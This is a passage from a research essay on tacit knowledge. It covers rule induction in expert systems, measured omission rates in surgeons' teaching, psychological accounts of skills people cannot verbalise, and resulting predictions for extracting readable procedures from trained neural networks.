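The vocabulary therefore affected both accuracy and readability, but not always together. The 15 differences made the trees much more accurate, but they remained hard to read. The unstructured tree was already perfectly accurate, and Shapiro's named concepts made his rules readable. Someone learning rules from the numbers inside a neural network starts with something like the raw chess coordinates. If the resulting tree is inaccurate or enormous, the network's procedure may still have a short description in terms that nobody has supplied yet.

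### Bloomfield's objection

In the later 1980s Brian Bloomfield of the Open University challenged the claim that induction could relieve the bottleneck. He argued in *Capturing expertise by rule induction* that the method still left the hardest decisions to the expert. Experts who cannot explain their own skill may also be unable to choose examples that cover it or list all the attributes it depends on.

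An irrelevant attribute can also look useful. Bloomfield borrowed an example from another critic, Fox, in which a program learns to diagnose a disease from patients' records. If every patient in the records has a different age, age separates them perfectly, even if it has nothing to do with the disease. An expert would notice this mistake but might miss a more plausible one.

Bloomfield also gave Expert-Ease the coordinates of ten points on a graph and labelled each by whether it lay on the line *x* = *y*. The program divided the graph into regions marked "yes" and "no", and would classify any new point by its region, without finding the rule itself. The chess trees that used raw coordinates had the same problem, because they also had no attribute for comparing two numbers.

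His deepest doubt was whether an induced rule describes what the expert knows. An expert may find a rule plausible without using it, and may even start describing his work in terms of attributes because the knowledge engineer expects him to.

Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, replied that experts regularly supplied good examples, citing the soybean result. They argued that missing attributes would defeat any method of acquiring knowledge, and that induction at least helped experts find the gaps and discard attributes that made no difference. On the line *x* = *y*, they said that no rule, whether written by a person or a program, can go beyond the language available to express it. They also said that induction had been faster, cheaper and more accurate than interviews in many practical cases. Michie disclosed that he was a director of the company that sold Expert-Ease.

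The soybean result is not a good answer to Bloomfield's point about examples. AQ11 learned from a collection of past diagnoses, so the experiment did not test whether a pathologist could choose the cases a learner needs.

In *More comments on rule induction*, Bloomfield then questioned how much the software helped with missing attributes. Expert-Ease shows that an attribute is missing when two examples have the same attributes but different verdicts. The expert can remove the contradiction by adding any attribute that happens to separate the two examples. To know whether that attribute is relevant, the expert has to think about the field and give reasons, which is the slow work that induction was supposed to avoid. Bloomfield also knew of a case in which having to supply examples had proved "traumatic". His source was A. J. Roycroft, an endgame specialist who had spent 18 months at the Turing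 Institute, where Michie worked.

Shapiro's study partly supports both sides. As Bloomfield said, the bottleneck moved to the choice of attributes, which took the masters a lot of work. But they were able to do that work, and induction supplied what they could not state when questioned, which was how they combined the attributes.

Bloomfield's doubt about whether experts use the induced rules mattered less for this ending. Shapiro could compute the correct result for all 209,718 positions, so he could show that his rules worked even if no master thought that way. In medicine, nobody can check every patient, so a physician has a much better reason to trust a rule on a new case if they understand why it should hold.

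### Learning from recorded pilots

Behavioural cloning reduces the expert's part further, to performing the task. Researchers record the expert doing it, for example flying a simulated aircraft, and an algorithm learns which action the expert takes in each situation. Somebody still has to decide which measurements to record.

In the 1960s, Michie and Chambers trained a program on a person's attempts to balance a pole on a moving cart. They pointed out that the program could outperform the person. People sometimes make the wrong move even in a familiar situation, but a program that always takes the action the person chose most often in that situation leaves out the occasional mistakes.

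Michie cites a review by Urbancic and Bratko that found this "clean-up effect" in all four tasks it covered: pole balancing, flight simulation, crane control and telephone-line scheduling. The best programs learned from one person's recordings, perhaps because two people can succeed with styles that do not combine well. But the method did not work reliably on every set of recordings, and the programs often performed badly when the task changed. Their rules gave some insight into the person's strategy but did not clearly show its goals or the reasons behind it.

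A later version of the pole task shows why the goals matter. The score depended mainly on how often the cart crossed the middle of the track. The expert's errors and corrections carried the cart back and forth across the middle. The program learned from him to stay near the middle, but it balanced the pole more steadily, so it crossed less often and scored poorly. It had learned the expert's actions without learning what they were for. By the mid-1990s, researchers were trying to add explicit goals.

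### Industrial use

Structured induction had more success in industry than in universities. RuleMaster, an early product, let developers arrange learned rules in a hierarchy. WILLARD, a system built with it, forecast severe thunderstorms in the central United States. Its developers produced its 30 modules from about 140 examples. EARL diagnosed faults in large electrical transformers for an insurance company. In all 30 test cases, it agreed with the expert it was based on.

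By the mid-1990s a small Swedish company, Novacast, had used similar tools to build an adviser on value-added tax with more than 150 modules and about 3,000 rules. It had also built a system that predicted whether breast cancer would recur within five years of surgery. Michie reports that this system was about 80 per cent accurate, compared with 40 per cent for specialists. The specialists also preferred its rules to the results of statistical methods and neural networks because they could read and check the rules.

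The accuracy figures need caution because Michie got them from Novacast's director and the data covered only about 180 operations. The specialists' score is also suspiciously low. Always giving the more common answer to a yes-or-no question is right at least half the time, and the specialists in Michalski's study of breast cancer recurrence did much better than 40 per cent.

These projects still needed a lot of the experts' time. When Michie was technical director of a similar company, its contracts usually specified how many hours a month a specialist would spend on the work. He thought academic researchers neglected structured induction mainly because universities had no comparable way to secure an expert's time.

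## Surgeons: how many steps experts leave out when they teach

Engineers who built expert systems usually found out that a rule was missing when the program got a case wrong, and they could not count the rules still missing. Researchers in surgical education have tried to count the steps that experts leave out. They record an expert surgeon teaching an operation, then compare what the surgeon says with a fuller list of steps.

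Surgery is well suited to counting the steps experts leave out because an operation has a definite beginning and end, and its steps come in a fairly fixed order. Surgeons at teaching hospitals also train residents as part of their job, so they are used to explaining what they do and have little reason to hold anything back.

### Building a reference procedure

The fuller list comes from cognitive task analysis (CTA), a set of interview methods that Wang's group had used with maths tutors. In *Cognitive Task Analysis*, Brown, Power and Gore (2024) recommend it as a rigorous way to draw out and record how experts think. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) used it to build a list for open cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which the surgeon cuts into the airway through the front of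 the neck and inserts a breathing tube.

A study of omissions typically has five stages:

1. An expert teaches or describes the operation without help, and the researchers transcribe the description.
2. An interviewer questions several experts separately. Campbell's team asked six trauma surgeons about the goal of the operation, the equipment, the main steps, and when to operate and when not to. For each decision, the surgeons also had to give the conditions for choosing each alternative.
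3. Each expert corrects the written version of his or her own interview.
4. The researchers combine the corrected versions into one list and send it to all the experts for further revision. The result is the reference procedure, which surgical papers often call the "gold standard".
5. The researchers go through the transcript from stage 1 and mark which steps of the reference procedure it contains.

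The expert's omission rate is then

omission rate = 1 − (steps stated ÷ steps in the reference procedure).

A surgeon who states 12 steps of a 30-step procedure has an omission rate of 60 per cent. Researchers usually calculate separate rates for actions and decisions. In a cricothyrotomy, for example, making a vertical cut 1.5 to 2.5 centimetres long is an action, while judging whether the patient needs the operation is a decision.

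### Three experts teach a cricothyrotomy

In 2010 three experts at the University of Southern California taught a cricothyrotomy on camera, then took part in CTA interviews about it. The researchers recruited three more surgeons for interviews and drew up a reference procedure of 46 steps. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) gives the average number of steps that the three teachers left out:

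| Kind of step | Steps in the reference | Average omitted | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Action | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decision | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

Taken together, the teachers omitted about 60 per cent of the steps. They were especially brief about technique, explaining how to carry out only 3.6 of the 27 action steps, or 13 per cent.

The omission rate for decisions is the least certain of the three because the reference procedure contained only five decisions. The three surgeons had 15 chances in total to mention one, and they missed about 11, an average of 3.6 each. If one surgeon had mentioned one more decision, the rate would have fallen by almost seven percentage points.

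At the start of the interview, before any prompting, the surgeons described an average of 20 of the 46 steps, and with prompting they reached 31. They could describe the 11 extra steps but had left them out at first, like the conditions that DEC's configurers added when they saw R1's mistakes.

Without prompting, the surgeons described 20 steps in the interview, hardly more than the 18 or so they had stated while teaching. They might have left steps out when teaching because they were busy with the operation or did not want to overload a beginner, but neither reason applied in the interview.

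### Three experts teach a colonoscopy

An earlier study, *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008), reports each surgeon's results separately. The researchers filmed three colorectal surgeons as each performed a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera, while teaching a second-year resident, who only watched. All three surgeons were known in their department as outstanding teachers, and the researchers had told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible.

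Afterwards the surgeons described the procedure again from memory and added anything they thought they had left out. The lead researcher then went through the films and questioned each surgeon about the decisions behind his or her actions. These interviews produced a list of 26 essential steps and a list of decision points. The table shows how much of each list the surgeons had stated while teaching.

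| Surgeon | Said what to do | Said how to do it | Stated the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

One step is to pass the camera through the splenic flexure, a sharp bend in the bowel near the spleen. A surgeon who mentions the bend gets credit in the first column, but a resident still has to learn how to steer around it. Surgeon C named half the steps and explained only about a quarter. On average, the three surgeons omitted 48 per cent of the steps by the looser standard and 65 per cent by the stricter one, so an omission rate is hard to interpret without its scoring rule.

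Sullivan and colleagues sometimes say the decision list has 14 items and sometimes 16. The percentages fit 16 better, because 25 per cent of 14 is not a whole number. The surgeons therefore seem to have stated seven, four and six decisions.

Some of those decisions depended on the patient. One is whether to remove a growth with a hot snare, a wire loop carrying an electric current, or a cold snare, which has no current. A surgeon whose patient had no growths had no reason to mention this choice. The list of steps also begins with obtaining consent and checking the equipment, which a surgeon might reasonably assume a doctor in her second year of training already knew about.

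The researchers, who filmed each surgeon only once, acknowledged that a more difficult patient might have prompted the surgeons to say more. They included the second description partly to rule out that the surgeons were simplifying for a beginner, and they reported that it was still incomplete. They did not score it separately, so it is impossible to tell how much it added.

### Where "70 per cent" comes from

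The 2019 review *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* states that experts typically fail to describe about 70 per cent of the analytical and critical decisions in a task. Articles on medical training often repeat a broader claim, that experts leave out about 70 per cent of what they know, and other writers extend the figure to all of a task's steps.

In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) interviewed ten trauma surgeons about emergency surgery to place a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury, in the large artery in the thigh. Four described the operation from memory, five had visual aids and surgical instruments in front of them, and one, chosen at random, had a cognitive task analysis interview. The other nine omitted nearly 70 per cent of the necessary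 decision steps.

In the same study, Clark and colleagues also report that CTA was about 70 per cent more complete and accurate than unaided description. This figure is easy to confuse with the first 70 per cent, but it compares two ways of questioning surgeons and depends on a single CTA interview. An eleventh surgeon approved the procedure that resulted from CTA. If the researchers used this procedure to score everyone, the surgeon who had supplied it in the CTA interview was bound to score well.

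The cricothyrotomy teachers omitted 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge and 73 per cent of the decisions, which seems to confirm the slogan, but they omitted only 51 per cent of the actions. The two studies are also not fully independent, since both come from a small field in which the same researchers often worked together. Richard Clark and Maura Sullivan, for example, co-wrote both the colonoscopy study and the shunt study.

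So the evidence for 70 per cent mainly concerns decisions in a few procedures, as described by surgeons without prompting. It doesn't show that experts can't state 70 per cent of their knowledge. The 2014 cricothyrotomy study found that prompting alone raised the share of steps described from 44 to 66 per cent. The neonatal review reports this gain as "22% more steps", but 22 is the difference in percentage points, and the number of steps rose by more than half, from 20 to 31.

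### How pooling can create omissions

The omission rate is based on the assumption that a complete account would contain every step in the reference procedure. That assumption may be false when the reference combines several people's methods.

Suppose three surgeons perform the same operation. They share 20 steps, and each adds five of their own, such as a preferred way of holding an instrument. A reference list that pools all their steps has 20 + 3 × 5 = 35. Even a surgeon who describes every step of her own method states only 25 of these, so her omission rate is 1 − 25/35, or 29 per cent.

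More generally, if *n* surgeons share *c* steps and each has *p* personal ones, a perfect account has an omission rate of

(*n* − 1)*p* ÷ (*c* + *np*).

With six surgeons and the same numbers of steps, the rate is 25 ÷ 50, or 50 per cent. Interviewing more experts therefore makes each account look less complete, unless the experts remove each other's personal steps when they revise the list.

Surgeons' accounts of the same task differ a great deal, even when the task is simple. For *Developing Cognitive Task Analysis–based Educational Videos for Basic Surgical Skills*, Yeung, McMillan and colleagues (2017) filmed and interviewed three surgeons for each of several skills, such as stitching skin and splinting a hand. The combined list for each skill had between 12 and 29 steps. Only 30 to 48 per cent of the steps on a list came from all three surgeons, and the average surgeon omitted 27 to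 40 per cent.

These figures could arise either because the surgeons used different methods or because they used the same method and forgot different parts of it. The surgeons reviewed the combined lists for accuracy, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, because a surgeon can accept a colleague's step as correct without doing it herself.

The cricothyrotomy results allow a rough correction. The average surgeon described 20 steps unprompted and 31 after prompting. If those 31 were the surgeon's whole method, the unprompted account left out 11 steps, or 35 per cent. If the method included all 46 steps, the unprompted account left out 57 per cent. The true omission rate for unprompted descriptions probably lies between these figures, as long as the surgeons did little that nobody mentioned.

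That condition may not hold, because a reference procedure can also be too short. It includes only steps that at least one expert managed to put into words. If all the surgeons rely on some change in the feel of the tissue and none of them can describe it, the procedure won't include it and its absence won't count as an omission. The omission rate can therefore measure knowledge that experts have not yet put into words, or that some find harder to put into words than others, but it can't detect knowledge that is impossible to put into words.

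### Comparing experts with their own actions

Comparing an expert's account with what the same expert did avoids the problem of personal steps. Chao and Salvendy (1994) recorded six expert programmers working on difficult troubleshooting problems, then used several methods to have them explain what they had done. No programmer reported more than 41 per cent of the actions in diagnosis, 53 per cent in debugging or 29 per cent in interpretation. Experts do leave out much of their own procedure, so pooling is unlikely to explain all of the surgeons' omissions.

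When Chao and Salvendy combined the accounts of all six programmers, coverage rose to 87, 88 and 62 per cent. Different programmers left out different things, so they could fill many of each other's gaps. This is the best argument for interviewing several experts, although pooling their accounts makes the omission rates harder to interpret.

Researchers disagree about how many experts are enough. Sullivan and colleagues chose three because work in other fields suggested that two to five were enough, but they did not know whether this was true of surgery. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, a set of recommendations from a European and an American surgical society, describes panels that typically have more than 15 experts. The interviewer can stop earlier if new interviews no longer add anything.

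The difference comes partly from purpose. The framework is for testing surgeons' skill, and a test should not penalise a surgeon for using a sound method that the panel happened not to use. A teacher can choose one good method and explain it fully.

Time also limits the size of a panel. The colonoscopy analysis took about 30 hours for three surgeons, while the framework allows three to six months.

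A step count weights every omission equally, whereas PUFF's engineers could see which missing rules changed a diagnosis. The colonoscopy lists include both lubricating the camera and judging how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. A resident would probably lubricate the camera without being told, but one who didn't know how hard to push could injure a patient.

### Neonatal nurses and the critical decision method

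In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method, an interview technique that starts from a real event instead of a general description. They first used it with firefighters.

The interviewer asks the expert for a difficult incident where their judgement made a difference. The expert tells the story once without interruption. The two then go back over it to establish the order of events and mark each point where the expert made a decision or came to see the situation differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what they were trying to achieve and what else seemed possible. Finally, the interviewer asks what the expert would have done if a particular sign had been absent, and whether a beginner would have noticed it.

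Beth Crandall, a colleague of Klein's, used the method with expert nurses in neonatal intensive care. Infection can kill a premature baby quickly, and experienced nurses sometimes recognised it before laboratory tests detected it. They tended to attribute this to intuition. When an interviewer took them through particular cases, they described specific signs they had seen, including some missing from the textbooks.

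In the surgical studies, an expert's account left out steps that were on a list made by other experts. The nurses' accounts, like PUFF's rules, included information that the textbooks did not.

A sign is useful for diagnosis only if it is more common in infected babies than in healthy ones, and the interviews cannot establish this for every sign. A nurse describing a past case knows that the baby turned out to be infected, and may remember the signs that fit and forget the others. To test the signs, nurses would have to record them before they knew the diagnosis, both for babies who proved to be infected and for those who did not.

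Simulation removes some of the uncertainty about what an expert saw. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation* (Militello, Salwei and colleagues) describes a study in which 102 anaesthesiologists each worked through four simulated emergencies and then answered questions about their decisions. Because the researchers designed the emergencies, they knew what was happening to the patient. They could also compare many people's accounts of the same case, which is impossible when each nurse describes a different baby.

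Training based on this kind of interview has continued. Militello, who has worked on CTA since the 1990s, reviewed her own research in 2026, and one of her case studies is a programme for recognising sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

### Whether fuller accounts help learners

If the omitted steps matter, people who learn from a fuller account should perform better. Campbell and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 26 medical students and surgical residents to either a cricothyrotomy course based on the reference procedure (12 people) or the usual course (14). Both groups had a lecture, saw a demonstration on a model and practised with guidance, but the lecture and the written aid for practice differed between the courses.

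Five surgeons then watched everyone perform the operation on a model, without knowing which course each person had taken. The CTA group averaged 17.75 points out of 19, and the other group averaged 15.14 (p = 0.006). The groups did not differ significantly on a written test of the actions and decisions.

The CTA group had two advantages besides a fuller account of the procedure. Its instructor was one of the surgeons who had helped create the reference procedure, while the other group's instructor had never seen it. The researchers also derived both the new course and the scoring checklist from that reference procedure, so the CTA group had practised from material that closely matched the test. The CTA group reported more confidence too, but the table of confidence ratings lists group sizes of 10 and 21, which do not match those in the rest of the paper.

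Learners in the usual course still scored about 80 per cent on the checklist. If teachers at the same university left out half the actions when they described the operation, their students must have learned many of those actions in another way, such as from the slides, by watching, or from corrections during practice.

Other trials have mostly favoured CTA. To compare trials that use different tests, researchers divide the difference between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. In Campbell's trial the standard deviation was about 2.4 points, so the 2.6-point advantage is about 1.1 standard deviations.

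*An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis by Tofel-Grehl and Feldon of training in several fields, which found that training based on cognitive task analysis (CTA) had an average advantage of 0.871 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average CTA learner would do better than about 81 per cent of the comparison group. The meta-analysis included fairly few studies, and the benefit varied considerably with the type of CTA and the setting.

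Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, later found larger effects. Their review covered 12 studies with 327 participants, but each main average came from only four trials. CTA training gave an advantage of 1.36 standard deviations in knowledge of the procedure (95 per cent confidence interval 0.67 to 2.05) and 2.06 in surgical trainees' technique (1.17 to 2.96).

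An advantage of 2.06 standard deviations would put the average CTA trainee ahead of about 98 per cent of the others. A better list of steps is unlikely to do this by itself. Edwards and colleagues had some concerns about bias, partly because most of the trials had no published protocol to check the results against. Many of the trials also changed other things besides the list of steps.

The 2021 review *Cognitive Training in Orthopaedic Surgery* describes six randomised trials of CTA tools, with 213 participants. Three of them tested Touch Surgery, an interactive phone application that combines CTA with virtual reality. In the largest, 100 medical students learned a wrist operation from either the application or a video lecture. The application group scored 89.3 per cent on a multiple-choice test, and the lecture group scored 75.6 per cent. The application group may have learned more because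 the content was more complete, or because they had to do something at each step instead of watching. Another trial, with 16 residents, compared a CTA tool for knee surgery with no extra learning material, so any sensible study aid might have helped.

To isolate the effect of the omitted steps, researchers would need to give both groups the same application, instructor and practice, and vary only whether the material came from CTA or from what an expert said without prompting. They would also need a measure that did not come from the CTA list, such as the rate of complications in patients.

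Only one study in Edwards's review measured outcomes in patients. Velmahos and colleagues taught surgical trainees to insert a central venous catheter, a tube placed in a large vein. The group taught with CTA had no complications and the group taught conventionally had two, but these are too few complications to show a difference.

Medical students benefited less than surgical trainees. Two trials of surgical technique enrolled only students, and neither found a significant advantage for CTA. Edwards and colleagues suggest that students need some experience of surgery before they can use detailed instructions. The students who used Touch Surgery did better on a written test, but they did not have to operate. The cricothyrotomy checklist's instruction to "confirm the location by touch" is enough for a resident who knows what the cartilage feels like. A student who has never felt it would need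 further instructions, or a chance to feel it on a patient with a teacher's help.

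## Why experts leave steps out, and what each explanation predicts for a trained network

Even with prompting, the surgeons in the cricothyrotomy study described only two-thirds of the reference procedure. Some of the missing steps probably belonged to other surgeons' methods. Psychologists, philosophers and engineers have proposed four main explanations for the rest. Practice may have made the steps automatic, the interviewer may have asked the wrong question or asked too late, the skill may never have consisted of rules, or the interview may create the rules instead of uncovering them. More than one explanation can apply to the same expert. The explanations matter for neural networks because they differ on whether there is a procedure to find and where to look for it.

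### Steps that practice makes automatic

The psychologist John Anderson proposed that people first learn a skill as facts they can state, then turn the facts into procedures by using them. A learner driver recites "clutch down, move the lever, clutch up". With practice the three steps merge into one, and the driver changes gear without recalling the instructions. In *Cognitive Emulation in Expert System Design*, a review of how far expert systems should imitate human thinking, Slatter adds that people can't easily delete or modify this "compiled" knowledge.

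The term "compilation" comes from programming, where it means translating readable instructions into machine code. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, also compare automatic steps to compiled code. In their view, people can report only what has passed through short-term memory, the small store of what they are attending to. Automatic steps bypass it, so they run faster but people can't report them.

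Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment by Dean and Martin in which this seems to happen. Participants memorised lists of paired items. After learning one list that paired A with B and another that paired B with C, they could use B as a link to learn A with C. Most said they had used at least one such link. A group that practised the final list for ten extra trials reported significantly fewer links. Extra practice may have made the links unnecessary, but participants may also have forgotten them before they were asked.

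A more serious objection to Anderson's account is that it requires the learner to have been able to state the steps at an early stage. Polanyi's cyclist never knew the formula for staying upright. No medical textbook recorded PUFF's rules, so the lung specialist probably didn't learn them as statements either.

### Controlling a sugar factory

In 1984 two Oxford psychologists tested whether people can acquire a skill without being able to explain it. The participants in Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, controlled simple computer simulations. One was a sugar factory, where they chose the number of workers each turn and tried to keep output at 9,000 tons. With workers in hundreds and output in thousands of tons, the factory followed the equation

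next output = 2 × workers − last output,

with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 12. On about two-thirds of turns, the program also moved the result up or down by 1 at random.

Suppose the factory has just made 6,000 tons. With 700 workers, it will next make 2 × 7 − 6 = 8, or 8,000 tons, before any random change. With 900 workers, it will make 12,000 tons, but if the manager keeps the same 900 workers, output will drop back to 6,000 tons on the following turn. The same number of workers can produce very different results, which makes the equation hard to guess.

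Practice made people better at controlling the simulations but no better at answering written questions about them. Teaching them how the simulations worked improved their answers, but it improved their control only if they also talked through the task as they did it. When Berry and Broadbent asked people how they had reached the target, many left the question blank and protested that they were "unable to put it into words".

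These results fit badly with Anderson's account, because control improved with no sign that people could at first state what they were doing. For a time, psychologists also took the results as evidence of two separate ways of learning, one of which produces knowledge that people can't report. Part of the evidence was that people who were better at control tended to give worse answers.

Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, offered a simpler explanation for that last result. The questions covered the factory's behaviour in many different situations, and someone who soon reaches the target stays near it and so sees fewer of them than a poor controller does. In their first experiment, with 38 students, those who had met more combinations of output and workforce in the second half of the task spent less time on target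 (correlation −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37).

Variety did not always help, though. In a second experiment, a group with a changing target met more combinations than a group with a fixed target, but answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 out of 24, compared with 9.7). The changing-target group may have met too many combinations to remember any of them well. The correlation between control and answers was too weak to be statistically significant in either experiment.

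The students' skill was modest. They were on target for an average of 7.6 turns in their first 30 and about 9 in their next 30. Buchner and colleagues simulated managers who employed 900 workers on every turn, and these averaged 10.3 turns out of 30. Five of the students had mentioned keeping the workforce at about 900, so a rule that anyone could put into words did about as well as the average student.

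Other researchers found that people could answer questions about specific situations. *Implicit learning* (Dienes and Berry, 1997), a review of the field, describes two studies that asked people what to do next in a given situation. People answered fairly well if they had already handled that situation successfully, but in one of the studies they were still at chance in new situations. They seemed to have memorised a table of situations and responses. Someone who relies on such a table can't correctly say what rule she is using, because she isn't using one, but she can say what she would do in a case she knows.

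Still, the explanations people volunteer fall short of what they can do. In another experiment that Dienes and Berry review, participants studied strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then judged whether new strings followed them too. They were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the researchers ran the participants' stated rules as a program, it scored 53 per cent. In the sugar factory task and a similar one, people's own control improved about 40 turns before their written instructions began to help other players.

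### Questions that come too late

Ericsson and Simon argue that psychologists often got poor reports because they asked for information that people had never attended to. An adult who adds 3 and 4 remembers the answer, so there are no steps to describe. If she multiplies 17 by 45 in her head, she has to hold 315 (7 × 45) in mind before she adds 450, and she can report the 315 if someone asks her immediately. An hour later she may have forgotten it. If someone then asks how she generally multiplies, she may describe the method she learned at school, whether or not she used it.

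The wording of a question can also affect the answer. People asked "Did you use this as an intermediate goal?" may say yes even if they did not. Ericsson and Simon consider it much better evidence if the person mentions the goal unprompted while thinking aloud. This casts some doubt on the extra steps the surgeons reported when prompted, since a surgeon may say yes to a sensible step they don't normally take.

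Most of the evidence from expert systems fits this explanation. For example, DEC's configurers could supply a missing condition once they saw R1's mistake. Klein's critical decision method also focuses on a particular incident, because people remember events better than they can summarise their habits.

But even in the laboratory, well-timed reports were incomplete. Wilson had people write down their rule for a concept on every trial while they were learning it. A week later, the learners and some strangers sorted a set of examples using only those notes. The learners' new sorting matched the strangers' more closely than it matched their own original sorting, so the notes had left out something the learners knew at the time. The differences were small. Ericsson and Simon point out that the average rule was only about eight words long, so longer notes might have closed the gap.

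This explanation could become impossible to disprove, because an interviewer can blame every omission on the question. Ericsson and Simon avoid this by specifying what good questions will not recover. For example, a person who recognises a face or a chess position has no intermediate steps in short-term memory to report. They cite de Groot's work on chess grandmasters, whose spoken reports tended to omit whatever had led them directly to a move. Their theory therefore implies that better questions would have helped more with R1 than with an expert who works mainly by recognising patterns.

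### Skill that never consisted of rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, took recognition as the model for all expertise. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), they accept that beginners follow rules. A novice chess player counts the material and tries to control the centre. A more experienced player sees that the king's side is weak, and an expert just sees the right move. The brothers argue that the expert no longer uses the beginner's rules or any others. In their account, the early rules influenced how the brain developed, which is why experts with similar training tend to agree, but nobody can find those rules in the expert's brain.

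Their evidence is that experts respond quickly and effortlessly, and become halting and clumsy if they go back to following rules. They also point out that neural networks can perform a task without applying any theory of it, and claim that no expert system had reached true expert level in a field where anyone could verify its performance.

Rules that algorithms learned from examples test that last claim well. The learned soybean rules ranked the right disease first far more often than the pathologists' own rules did, and Shapiro's chess rules were correct for every position in his ending. Expert-level rules therefore existed for both tasks, and the experts' failure to state them was not evidence against their existence.

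This evidence refutes the claim that explicit rules can never match an expert, but not the weaker claim that experts don't use rules. A chess master may see at a glance that a position is lost, even though Shapiro's trees reach the same conclusion by a series of tests. Dreyfus and Dreyfus could reply that both tasks were narrow and that people had already done the intuitive part by choosing the attributes. That is a fair limit on the evidence, but they would be conceding that rules can do the rest.

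Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes a similar case for large language models. If a set of human-readable rules could fully describe what such a model does, the set would be equivalent to an expert system. But expert systems have proved much weaker than language models, so Cheng argues that no such set can exist and concludes that the valuable abilities are exactly the ones that rules can't capture.

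The argument fails at the comparison with expert systems. The weak ones were particular programs, which people mostly wrote by hand after interviewing experts. The soybean experiment shows that rules in the same format can perform much better when an algorithm writes them, so the record of the 1980s can't establish a limit on all possible rules. Even if no readable set of rules covered everything a model does, some of its valuable skills might have short descriptions.

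Cheng also gives a reason why rules should fail, based on a story in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text, about a cook who carves an ox perfectly. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, the force he is using and the wear on the blade, which all affect one another. Cheng argues that a list of if-then rules can't express such continuous relationships, however long it is. But a formula often can, as Polanyi's rule for cyclists does by relating speed, tilt and steering in one sentence. Carving may have no formula short enough to write down, but someone would have to show this for carving specifically.

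### Rules that the interview creates

By the late 1980s some knowledge engineers had stopped describing their work as extraction. The best-known group, whose leading figures included Joost Breuker and Bob Wielinga in Amsterdam, developed KADS, a European method for building expert systems. They treated knowledge acquisition as modelling, in which the engineer and the expert build a description of the task that a program can use, whether or not it matches anything in the expert's head. Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who observed AI laboratories, criticised engineers for treating knowledge as a substance they could transfer from a person to a machine. She thought they overlooked how much their own choices shaped the result. Clancey had reached a similar position by 1993.

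Shapiro's chess ending is the best support for this view. ID3's single tree, Shapiro's nine trees and Duce's 553 rules all describe the same positions. Correct answers alone can't show which description, if any, matches how a master thinks. The masters also named Shapiro's intermediate concepts only when an interviewer questioned them.

The objection is that experts sometimes produce a rule the engineer could not have contributed to, as the experts at Expertech did when a prototype went wrong, so the expert must already have known something very close to that rule. Breuker and Wielinga themselves did not think the model was arbitrary. Slatter quotes their 1983 claim that knowledge-based systems overlap greatly with psychological models of the same task, because people had found it hard to think of more general intelligent methods than those of human experts.

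So engineers probably uncover some rules and construct others. With a human expert, it is very hard to tell which is which.

### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins classified tacit knowledge by what keeps people from stating it. People leave *relational* tacit knowledge unsaid because of how they deal with each other. The expert may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the listener doesn't know. Interviewers can recover this kind of knowledge by asking better questions, and it accounts for most of what DEC's configurers left out.

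*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the body and brain. Collins's standard example is balancing on a bicycle, because a rider can't apply the physics in time to stay upright. This category includes steps that practice has made automatic and much of the skill that Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe. Cheng rejects Collins's view that science can in principle explain such skills, for the same reason as in the story of the cook.

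*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living in that society. A cyclist in traffic, for example, has to know what drivers in that city expect of one another. Collins thought this kind was the hardest to make explicit, partly because the conventions keep changing. It is the kind closest to the view that the interview creates the rules, since a written list records how two people described a practice at one time.

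### Five predictions for trained networks

Procedure extraction means producing an explicit procedure from a trained network that a person or another program can follow. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases on which the procedure gives the same output as the network. The four explanations suggest different ways of going about it:

| Explanation | What it implies for a network | What should help |
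|---|---|---|
| Practice made the steps automatic | The steps still occur but do not appear in the answer | Examining the network's internal calculations |
| The question was wrong or late | A model can state more than it volunteers | Asking about particular cases as it works |
| The skill has no rules | Any readable procedure will only approximate the network | Using the network directly, or learning from its examples |
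| The interview creates the rules | Different researchers will find different procedures that fit equally well | Deciding what the procedure is for before extracting it |

The history of expert systems also supports five more specific predictions. Researchers should choose the tasks and pass marks before testing the predictions, or they could explain away almost any result.

1. **Self-reports will be fluent but incomplete.** A self-report is what a model says about how it reached an answer. Slatter notes that experts often explain their decisions from general principles, or rationalise them afterwards, because they have no access to the process itself. A language model should produce equally plausible accounts that leave out steps it depends on. *The prediction fails if* models with no special training in self-report describe their procedures so fully that another program can follow them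 and reproduce the models' answers, including the mistakes, and if tests of the models' internal calculations confirm the steps.

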